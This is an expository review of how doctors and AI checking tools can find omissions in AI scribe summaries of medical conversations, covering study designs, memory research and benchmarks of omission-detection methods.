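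Secret recording can lead participants to withdraw from a study when they learn of it. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, researchers collected data on 240 visits to 12 emergency physicians. When they revealed that the study had involved deception, three physicians withdrew over privacy concerns, which left 180 visits. If physicians with less accurate notes are more likely to withdraw, the study will overestimate how accurate physicians' notes are.

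Recording openly avoids the deception. For *Lost in transcription*, researchers filmed 135 surgical ward rounds with a small camera in plain view. Only the investigators watched the videos, which they then compared with the case notes. But staff who know someone will check their notes may write them more carefully than usual.

A recording also doesn't show which missing facts matter. Even with the full transcript, the AI model that Fox and colleagues used accepted few or most of the possible errors, depending on how strict its instructions were. Their method can also miss errors, because it considers only those that its searches propose. Researchers should at least finish their list of errors before they see what the reviewer flagged, so that her objections don't influence it.

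Serious errors are rare, which is the biggest practical difficulty. The Davis physicians reported 7 serious omissions in 356 notes. At that rate, researchers would need about 5,000 notes to collect 100 serious omissions, and someone would have to compare each note with its recording.

### Planting errors of equal importance

Researchers who plant errors know exactly how many there are and don't have to wait for them to occur. Raka and colleagues propose this for training doctors. After a practice visit with an AI scribe running, trainees would correct a note with planted errors, and instructors would track how many of each kind the trainees caught. Trainees would also rate their confidence in their review and compare that rating with how well they did. Raka and colleagues leave the formal design of such studies to future work.

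Comparing kinds of error fairly requires errors of similar importance. If the omission concerns parking and the fabrication concerns a cancer diagnosis, a difference in detection is weak evidence about omissions in general. One solution is to build all the errors around the same fact, as the example below does with the skipped tablet.

| Version of the summary | What it contains about the tablets |
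|---|---|
| Correct | Skips evening tablet because of cost |
| Omission | Nothing about skipped tablets |
| Fabrication | Skips evening tablet because of cost; also skips morning tablet |
| Reframing | Sometimes forgets evening tablet |

Each of the three errors could lead the next doctor to choose the wrong remedy, and each reviewer would see only one version. The errors still aren't perfectly equal, because skipping the morning tablet as well might be more dangerous than forgetting only the evening one.

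People and models often disagree about importance unless they share a written standard. In research on AI checkers by Fox and colleagues, two AI models graded the importance of the same details, and their grades agreed at only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, such as whether the next clinician would act differently because of the error, agreement rose to 0.66. Some of that improvement may be due to differences between the two tests, which used different pairs of models and partly different details. A clinician from outside the team later graded 12 errors by the same criteria, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

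Planting an omission is also hard because notes repeat facts. Of 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in clinical notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. They tried to remove a fact completely 126 times, but only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If researchers delete the skipped tablet from the medication section but leave "discussed cheaper alternatives" in the plan, they give the reviewer a hint.

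The rest of the summary has to be correct too. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags a real error that the researchers overlooked would be marked as raising a false alarm. Fox and colleagues repaired 98 clinical notes to serve as clean versions, but 17 still failed the strictest check.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the errors that software really makes. Researchers could address this by copying errors found in audits, such as a note that lists a planned ECG as already done. Reviewers who know about the experiment will probably look harder than they would at the end of an ordinary clinic. If researchers hid the experiment in real care, a planted error that the doctor missed could harm the patient, so they would have to stop the altered note before it reached the record and file a correct one instead.

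### Comparing two people's lists

If nobody recorded the conversation, two participants can separately list what the summary leaves out. Researchers can then use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many omissions both participants missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area from how many they catch twice.

Suppose the doctor finds 6 omissions and the patient finds 5, and 2 are on both lists. The patient found 2 of the doctor's 6, or a third. If he also found a third of all the omissions, and he found 5, there must be 15 in total:

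*Estimated total = 6 × 5 / 2 = 15*

Together they found 9 different omissions (6 + 5 − 2), so the estimate implies 6 more that neither found. It also implies that the doctor caught 40% of all the omissions and the patient 33%.

The formula follows from the assumption that one person finding an omission doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Let *N* be the true number of omissions, and let the two people find shares *a* and *b* of them. About *a* × *b* × *N* omissions will then appear on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap gives (*aN* × *bN*) / *abN*, which is *N*.

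The study of memoranda shows how wrong the assumption of independence can be. A week after their conversations, the people who had written a memorandum recalled 18% of the idea units, and their partners recalled 13%. If their memories had been independent, both would have recalled about 2.3% of the idea units (0.18 × 0.13). Somers reports 4.7%, twice as many. For a conversation with 100 idea units, the formula would therefore give an estimate of 18 × 13 / 4.7, or about 50, half the true number.

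This makes sense, because some remarks are more memorable than others and both people tend to remember the same ones. If the doctor and the patient overlap to the same degree, the true number of omissions in the example is about 30, not 15, and both people missed 21 of them. But the correction is rough. The percentages are averages over 21 pairs, and if some pairs remembered more than others, that alone would raise the average overlap. The study also tested recall of whole conversations, whereas two people reading the same summary may overlap even more, because the same lines remind them of the same things.

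The estimate can also be too high. A patient may mostly notice that his worries are missing, while his doctor notices missing test results, so the omissions they find would overlap less than chance predicts. False alarms also raise the estimate. If two of the doctor's six "omissions" were things that nobody had said, the correct calculation would be 4 × 5 / 2 = 10.

Chance also affects the estimate a great deal when the lists are this short. One shared omission instead of two would double the estimate to 30, three would lower it to 10, and with none the formula gives no answer. Adding up the results from many summaries is better than trusting the estimate for one.

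The two people must also make their lists before they discuss the summary, or their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Someone then has to decide whether "money worries" and "skips tablet because of cost" are the same omission. Even with these problems, the method is better than counting only the nine omissions that somebody noticed. If people mostly remember the same things and raise few false alarms, the estimate will usually still be too low, but closer to the true total than nine.

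### Counting the false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Fox and colleagues, for example, had an AI model look for errors in 156 clinical texts that each contained a false statement and 144 that contained none. With one instruction, it flagged 87.8% of the faulty texts and 52.8% of the correct ones. When they also told it to check for completeness, it flagged 96.8% of the faulty texts, but also 72.9% of the correct ones.

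The second instruction made the model more likely to flag any text, but no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. When the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each version flagged no more than 10% of the correct texts, both caught the same share of the faulty ones. The second instruction seems better only if one ignores the correct texts. A training course or a warning about AI errors could likewise make a doctor more suspicious without making them better at telling faulty texts from correct ones.

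Any test of reviewers needs correct summaries as well as faulty ones. Two clinicians checked the audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, and agreed that nearly every item they were shown was an error. Neither set of items included any that were definitely not errors, so nobody can tell whether the clinicians were right or just tended to agree.

A reviewer may raise a false alarm about an omission by adding something that nobody said, reporting a fact as missing when it is elsewhere in the summary, or asking for a detail that is true but unimportant. Only the first puts false information into the record, so it makes sense to count the three separately.

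### Why a doctor's own note is a poor standard

Clinicians' notes contain errors, so they are an unreliable standard for checking an AI summary of the same conversation when no recording exists. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and every note had at least one discrepancy that could affect a patient's care or how a reader understood the case. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

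The 100% figure depends partly on the method, since a single AI model did the checking under a strict standard and the notes in one collection were deliberately brief. But other studies also found many gaps. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the clinicians' notes. Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues that patients had raised, and only 21 did so for the issues that clinicians had raised. Most notes also left something out.

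If the doctor's note and the AI summary both leave out the skipped tablet, comparing them will not reveal the omission. If only the AI summary mentions it, the mention may even be counted as a fabrication. The doctor's note can show what she considered worth recording, but not everything the patient told her.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would combine recordings with planted errors. Researchers would record real conversations with everyone's consent and keep the recordings to themselves. They could start with ordinary work meetings, where a mistake would do less harm, and then move on to medical visits.

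Before anyone reviewed a summary, the researchers would list the important facts in each conversation. People and AI could make this list together. In their research on AI checkers, Fox and colleagues had AI extract facts from consultations the team had written. In the 27 consultations that passed the team's checks, the AI found 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed. Across all 30 consultations, it found 13 important facts that the authors had missed.

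The researchers would then write an accurate summary of each conversation and either leave it unchanged or plant one error. Planted omissions should include expected items, such as an allergy status, and facts particular to the conversation, such as the skipped tablet. Each participant would review the summary only once, because a second reading would also test memory of the summary. The review would take place within minutes for some participants, after about four hours for others and after a week for the rest. At each delay, half would have the transcript and half only their memory, and the software would log whether those with the transcript opened it.

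People who were not in the conversation should review the same summaries without the transcript. If they notice an omission as often as the participants do, the text itself contains clues to the omission and memory adds little. The difference between the two groups' detection rates would show how much having been there helps.

After a doctor approves a summary that leaves out a patient's skipped tablets, the researchers could ask her whether anything is missing, and then whether the patient said anything about skipping tablets. If she remembers at the first question, she probably hadn't looked for gaps, whereas remembering only at the second means she needed a reminder. She might also say she remembered all along but didn't think it belonged in the note. Because these questions reveal the purpose of the study, the researchers should ask them only after each participant's last summary.

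Researchers would need about 170 summaries with each kind of error to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between detection rates of 50% and 35%, and about 500 for a difference between 33% and 25%. These numbers apply to a single delay, with or without the transcript, and would be higher if each person reviewed several summaries.

The number of errors required also conflicts with the need for realism. If only one summary in ten contains an error, as might be typical of a good tool, 170 errors of each of three kinds would require 5,100 summaries. If half contain one, 1,020 would be enough, but reviewers would soon become suspicious. Researchers could run the main experiment with frequent errors and a smaller one with rare errors to see how much detection falls.

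The results could distinguish between explanations for why people miss omissions. If the main problem is recall, the gap between detection rates for fabrications and omissions should widen as the delay grows, and access to the transcript should close much of it. If people don't look for what is missing, the gap should remain even with the transcript open. If reviewers working only from memory catch matched omissions and fabrications equally often after four hours, the idea that omissions are harder to notice would lose most of its support, at least for doctors who review their notes on the same day.

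## What helps a reviewer find what is missing?

Without a recording, a reviewer's best option is probably to write down the key points before opening the summary, so that she looks for what she remembers instead of only checking what is on the page. Her list will still leave out anything she has forgotten. Software that compares the summary with the transcript can find some of those facts if it runs before the organisation deletes the transcript, but the best methods so far either miss most omissions or raise many false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested either approach with people who review AI summaries of their own conversations from memory.

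### Reviewing at once

A doctor can review each draft before she sees the next patient instead of at the end of the clinic. She then has less time to forget what was said, and she can't confuse this dizzy patient with one she sees later.

The evidence that checking sooner helps is indirect. Students in Maki's experiment missed far more deleted details after a week than after ten minutes, but people who checked their own altered witness statements did as well after two days as after half an hour. Neither experiment tested people who had several similar conversations before the check, as clinicians do during a morning clinic.

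An immediate review can't help a doctor remember what she never took in. If the patient mentioned the cost of his tablets while she was looking up a dose, she may have nothing to remember even a minute later. The experiments on part-list cueing suggest that reading an incomplete draft while the visit is fresh could interfere with her recall. She can avoid this by recalling the visit immediately and reading the draft afterwards.

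### Writing down the key points first

After the visit, before opening the draft, the doctor takes a minute to write down what the next clinician would need to know, such as "dizzy, might be inner ear, skips evening tablet because of cost". She then looks for each point in the draft. Because the skipped tablet is on her list, she looks for it even if the draft leaves it out. Normally she would check only whether each line of the draft is true, which wouldn't lead her to the omission.

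In the rough model from earlier, a reviewer catches an important omission 29% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). A written list should mainly improve her attention and her chance of noticing the gap. If both values rise to 0.95, she catches 36% (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8). The figure can't exceed 50%, because in this model she remembers only half of the important facts.

Even the memoranda that Somers describes captured only about a quarter of a conversation. But key points are easier to remember than small talk, so a doctor's list should cover a larger share of what matters. The list also doesn't fade as memory does, so if she reads the draft in the evening, she can compare it with what she knew at noon.

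More than half of the Yale students who read an AI note after writing their own noticed omissions in it. But the study had no group that read the AI note without writing one first, so it can't show how much their own notes helped.

### When recalling first backfires

Recalling an event can make people more likely to accept false details about it later. In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) showed 36 students about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered questions about 24 details, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant (a hypodermic syringe), while the other half played Tetris.

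After about 25 minutes of other tasks, everyone heard an eight-minute recap that got eight details wrong. For example, it replaced the syringe with a rag soaked in chloroform. On the final test, the students who had answered the early questions were about 20 percentage points more likely to report the false details. The researchers had expected the early test to protect students from the recap's errors. The difference was about the same size in 60 older adults.

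Psychologists call this **retrieval-enhanced suggestibility**. In a further experiment, 48 students reported everything they remembered for each question, whether or not they thought it was right. Those who had taken the early test recalled the true detail about as often as the others (54% and 52%), but recalled the false one 21 percentage points more often. The early test seems to have helped them learn the false version without erasing the true one. *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm* (Gordon and Thomas, 2013) offers a similar explanation. Chan and colleagues also suggest that recalling a memory may make it temporarily easier to disrupt.

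The effect doesn't always occur. *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* describes early recall as increasing both accurate memory and suggestibility. LaPaglia and Chan (2012), in *Retrieval Does Not Always Enhance Suggestibility*, report that early recall can help witnesses identify a face.

These findings are a reason to recall the key points in writing rather than skip recalling them. The students had no warning that the recap contained errors and no copy of their earlier answers. A doctor who wrote "might be inner ear" can compare that with the draft's "Dizziness of inner-ear origin" and see the difference. If she only recalls the visit in her head, she has no note to compare with the draft, and she could remember the draft's version more firmly than if she had not recalled the visit at all.

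### A list of expected topics

A standard list of topics can remind the reviewer of things that didn't come to mind. For a medical visit, it might cover allergies, how the patient actually takes his medication, his circumstances at home, his worries, and what should happen next. Audits of AI summaries can help identify topics for the list, since a tool that often leaves out social details will probably keep doing so. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* similarly recommends a targeted check for predictable errors, such as a statement that stays in the draft after the speaker has corrected it.

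The prompts that helped patients in the study by Laws and colleagues were about the specific points they had forgotten. A general topic gives the reviewer less to go on. The wording probably matters too. A doctor can answer yes to "Is there a medication section?" without thinking about the patient, but to answer "What did he tell me about taking his tablets?" she has to recall the conversation.

A reviewer can't use a list to catch an omission on a topic nobody anticipated, and may still be tempted to fill in an empty heading with the usual answer.

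### Asking the other participant

The other person in the conversation may remember what the reviewer has forgotten. In *MEMCONS*, the memorandum writers recalled 18% of the idea units after a week and their partners recalled 13%, with only 4.7% recalled by both. Together they recalled about 26%, almost 50% more than the writers alone, but neither recalled the remaining 74% or so.

These figures may understate the benefit for important facts. The patient doesn't have to remember the conversation to know that he skips his evening tablet. But he may not realise that skipping it matters, or he may be embarrassed to bring it up again.

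It is better to ask the patient what he considers important before he sees the summary, because the same incomplete text could otherwise steer both his memory and the doctor's. At the end of the visit, while the software is still recording, the doctor can go over the main points aloud and ask what she has missed. This lets the patient correct her and gives the software another chance to pick up the facts. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* recommends saying things clearly aloud for a similar reason, but whether a spoken recap reduces omissions is still untested.

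The two may also disagree about what one of them said. If there is no recording, the fairest solution is often to write down both accounts and note who gave each.

### Keeping the record for a limited time

Only a source record can supply a fact that both people have forgotten. For the review, the organisation needs to keep the record until the reviewer has finished and the other participant has had a few days to object. Some of the retention periods described earlier are long enough, but they help only if reviewers can open the record.

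One reason to keep transcripts longer is to audit care. Misrai and colleagues want hospitals to use them this way because notes capture a doctor's reasoning and a patient's preferences only indirectly. They also want vendors to timestamp each speaker's turns and report how often their speech recognition gets words wrong.

A reviewer who has a record of the conversation may still miss what the summary left out. In an eight-person study described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants who had to check AI answers without being shown the relevant source passages often resorted to keyword search. A reviewer can find an omission this way only if they already suspect what is missing.

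Transcripts also contain errors, and listening to a whole visit to find them takes too long. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (2026) proposes using disagreement between speech recognition models to choose which passages a person should check. If the models produce different text for the same stretch of audio, at least one of them is wrong, and a reviewer can listen to that stretch first.

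### Links between the summary and the conversation

Some tools link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links in AI summaries of medical notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the original note. The 20 people in the main analysis, most from a patient advisory council, answered questions with and without the links.

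When the summary contained a hallucination, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them. When experts had already verified the summary, the share rose only from 75% to 90%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Of the 159 links that experts checked, 129 were completely correct.

These links help much less with omissions, because when a fact is missing, the summary has no phrase for the reader to check. Even if every sentence links to a correct passage, the summary can leave out the most important fact in the conversation.

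Links from the source to the summary are more promising. Readers in the same study could hold down a key to highlight every source passage that appeared in the summary, so anything left unhighlighted was missing from it. But the study didn't test whether this helps people find omissions, and most of a long conversation would stay unhighlighted because summaries are meant to leave most of it out. Reviewers would still need a way to tell important omissions, like the skipped tablet, from unimportant ones, like the talk about parking.

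### Can software find the omissions?

Like people, AI models have had difficulty finding missing content. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71.2 on a 100-point score that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When the researchers asked three models to find added lines instead, the models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

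The task involved no judgement about importance, and the models had both texts in front of them. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention is hard to focus on a gap because a gap contains no text. Marking where each missing line had been improved scores by 35.7% on average. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. But checking real summaries is harder, because the checker has to work out both where the gaps are and which ones matter.

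More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Small models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They suggested additions even when a list was complete, but found the items that were actually missing only 10% to 15% of the time. The gap was smaller for a stronger model, GPT-5.1, mainly because it suggested more additions. A doctor will have the same problem if a warning about omissions makes her add more without remembering more.

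### The benchmark of 500 pairs

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released the most detailed test with medical notes, a benchmark of 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies a fact is missing from its main place in the note, and in the other 202 something has been added or altered.

The researchers first tested eight simple "judges", AI models that read the transcript and the note and look for problems. The judges differed in whether they looked for gaps as well as unsupported content, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. The researchers measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the matching note without the flaw, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

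In ordinary use, a judge has to assess a single note without a clean version to compare it against. The table compares two of the simple judges on this task with two methods that list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, score from eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
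| Simple judge, yes or no from eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% | A verdict |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its importance and a transcript quote |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The yes-or-no judge flagged the most notes with omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the clean ones. Both fact-listing methods distinguished notes with omissions from clean ones much better. They did even better on omissions graded critical. The separate check caught 39.7% of these, and the single prompt caught 58.9%.

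In the separate check, a model first extracts the important facts from the transcript without access to the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The software then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if a critical one is missing. With the single prompt, the model follows a similar procedure in one step. An automatic optimiser wrote that prompt, which worked well only after the researchers allowed the model to reason more.

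The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. A judge that received the list but still gave one overall score separated the pairs at 0.634, compared with 0.570 without the list. A method that judged each fact separately reached 0.786. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an overall score. If the same is true of people, a doctor should tick off her key points one by one instead of reading the draft and asking whether it seems complete.

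Both methods did poorly when the omitted fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, nearly always under a different heading. Of 57 such omissions, the separate checks caught none and the single prompt caught four. A person with a list of expected topics might do better, because she would look under "Allergies" and find nothing. The separate checks also did poorly on added or altered content (0.661), so they can't replace a check for fabrications.

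The researchers sell AI evaluation tools, designed the separate check themselves, and set the rules for flagging notes after seeing some of the results. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the separate check and the best simple judge disagreed. The physician did not know which system had reached which conclusion, and agreed with the separate check in all ten cases.

Real notes were harder to check. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 87 notes from commercial scribes that had a verified omission and 174 in which their audit had found no error. At the original settings, the separate check flagged 51.7% of the notes with verified omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the other notes may point to real omissions that the strict audit rejected. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold to these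 notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would have to adjust its own tool in a similar way.

### Checking against health records

If the recording is gone, software can still compare a summary with the patient's written records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) did this for summaries of hospital stays. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in the records a doctor would include in a summary. To check a new AI summary, the system takes the 100 sentences it ranks highest and uses a language model to identify which are missing from the summary.

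Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the omissions the system suggested. At least one of them considered 141 (56.4%) clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 71. A comparison system that used a language model to judge importance did worse, with 83 considered meaningful by at least one clinician and 17 by both. The clinicians may have accepted some suggestions too readily, and the study couldn't check this because it included none that were known to be wrong. It also didn't measure how many omissions the system missed.

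This approach can't detect that a summary leaves out something never written down before, such as a patient's remark that he skips his evening tablet. The model also learns what matters from doctors' past choices, so if they have usually left out money worries, it will tend to rate those worries as unimportant too.

### From recall to recognition

Software that finds possible omissions lets a reviewer recognise a missing fact instead of having to recall it. Before the hospital deletes the transcript, the software could show the doctor a short list of facts that seem to be missing, including "Skips evening tablet because of cost". She would then decide whether each fact belongs in the note, and she could check the exact words while the transcript exists.

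The best evidence that such lists help comes from the small study by Bedi and colleagues, in which three clinicians had the source text open. Without highlights, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. When the system highlighted source sentences that seemed important and missing, the clinicians and the system together found 79.0%. The system alone found 56.7%, and the clinicians added another 22.3%. Reviews took no longer with the highlights.

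The 79.0% is the share of omissions that the review brought to light, whether or not the clinicians corrected them. In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the highlights. The clinicians' own share rose only to 60.3%, and that rise could have been due to chance. Showing a reviewer what is missing may therefore not be enough to get it into the summary.

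A list with gaps could also make her less likely to look for other omissions. Suppose she catches 54% of the omissions on the list, and 29% of the others if she keeps searching her memory but only 10% if she trusts the list and mostly stops. The 54% is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.8, where 0.85 is the share of points that patients in the study by Laws and colleagues recalled with or without a prompt. The table shows the overall share of important omissions she would catch. All the values are illustrative.

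| Share of omissions on the list | She keeps searching | She mostly stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 21% |
| 50% | 42% | 32% |
| 75% | 48% | 43% |

Without a list, she would catch 29% of the omissions. If she stops searching because she has a list that contains only a quarter of them, she will catch fewer. With these values, the list has to contain about 43% of the omissions to make up for the searching she no longer does.

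The experiment with reasons why a car won't start showed that people tend to overlook what a list leaves out. But the clinicians who saw highlights found slightly more omissions themselves, so there is no sign that they stopped looking. They had the source text, though, and a reviewer with only her memory may be more tempted to rely on the list. She can reduce this risk by writing down her own key points before she sees it.

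The list and the summary can also omit the same information. If speech recognition garbles "I can't afford them", both may leave out why the patient skipped the tablets. The list can also contain false items, and a doctor who has forgotten most of the visit might accept one because it sounds plausible. Each item should therefore come with its passage from the transcript, and with the audio if the wording is in doubt.

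### Time and privacy

The software itself is cheap. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the separate check cost $0.45 per note and the single prompt cost less than $0.05. Lin and colleagues' software took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

The reviewer's time is a much larger burden. Experts working for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a summary of about 150 words, and its links, against a source of about 300 words. Reviews in the study by Bedi and colleagues took about 11 minutes. Clinicians in the Hawaii pilot spent half that time on all their note work for an appointment, so few doctors could do such a review after every visit.

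False alarms also take time. Suppose 15 of 100 notes have an important omission. At the benchmark rates, the separate check would flag about six notes, four of them correctly, and miss 11 of the 15. The single prompt would flag about 11, half of them correctly, and miss nine or ten. Doctors could manage that much extra work, but an unflagged note could still easily have an omission. If the software flagged 44% of the notes without an important omission, as the single prompt did with real notes at its original setting, doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

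Protecting privacy can mean using a less accurate model. A hospital can avoid giving an outside company access to transcripts by running a small model on its own computers. But the small model that Bedi and colleagues tested had to highlight 83.5% of the sentences in medical conversations to meet their target for missed omissions, which would save a clinician little reading. A stronger commercial model had to highlight 29.3%.

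An automated check can run within minutes of the conversation, and the reviewer can go through the results the same day, so the organisation doesn't need to keep the recording for long. The list of missing facts is sensitive too, since it may contain remarks about relatives or money that the summary rightly left out. Once the reviewer has dealt with the list and the other participant has had a chance to object, the organisation can delete it along with the audio and transcript.
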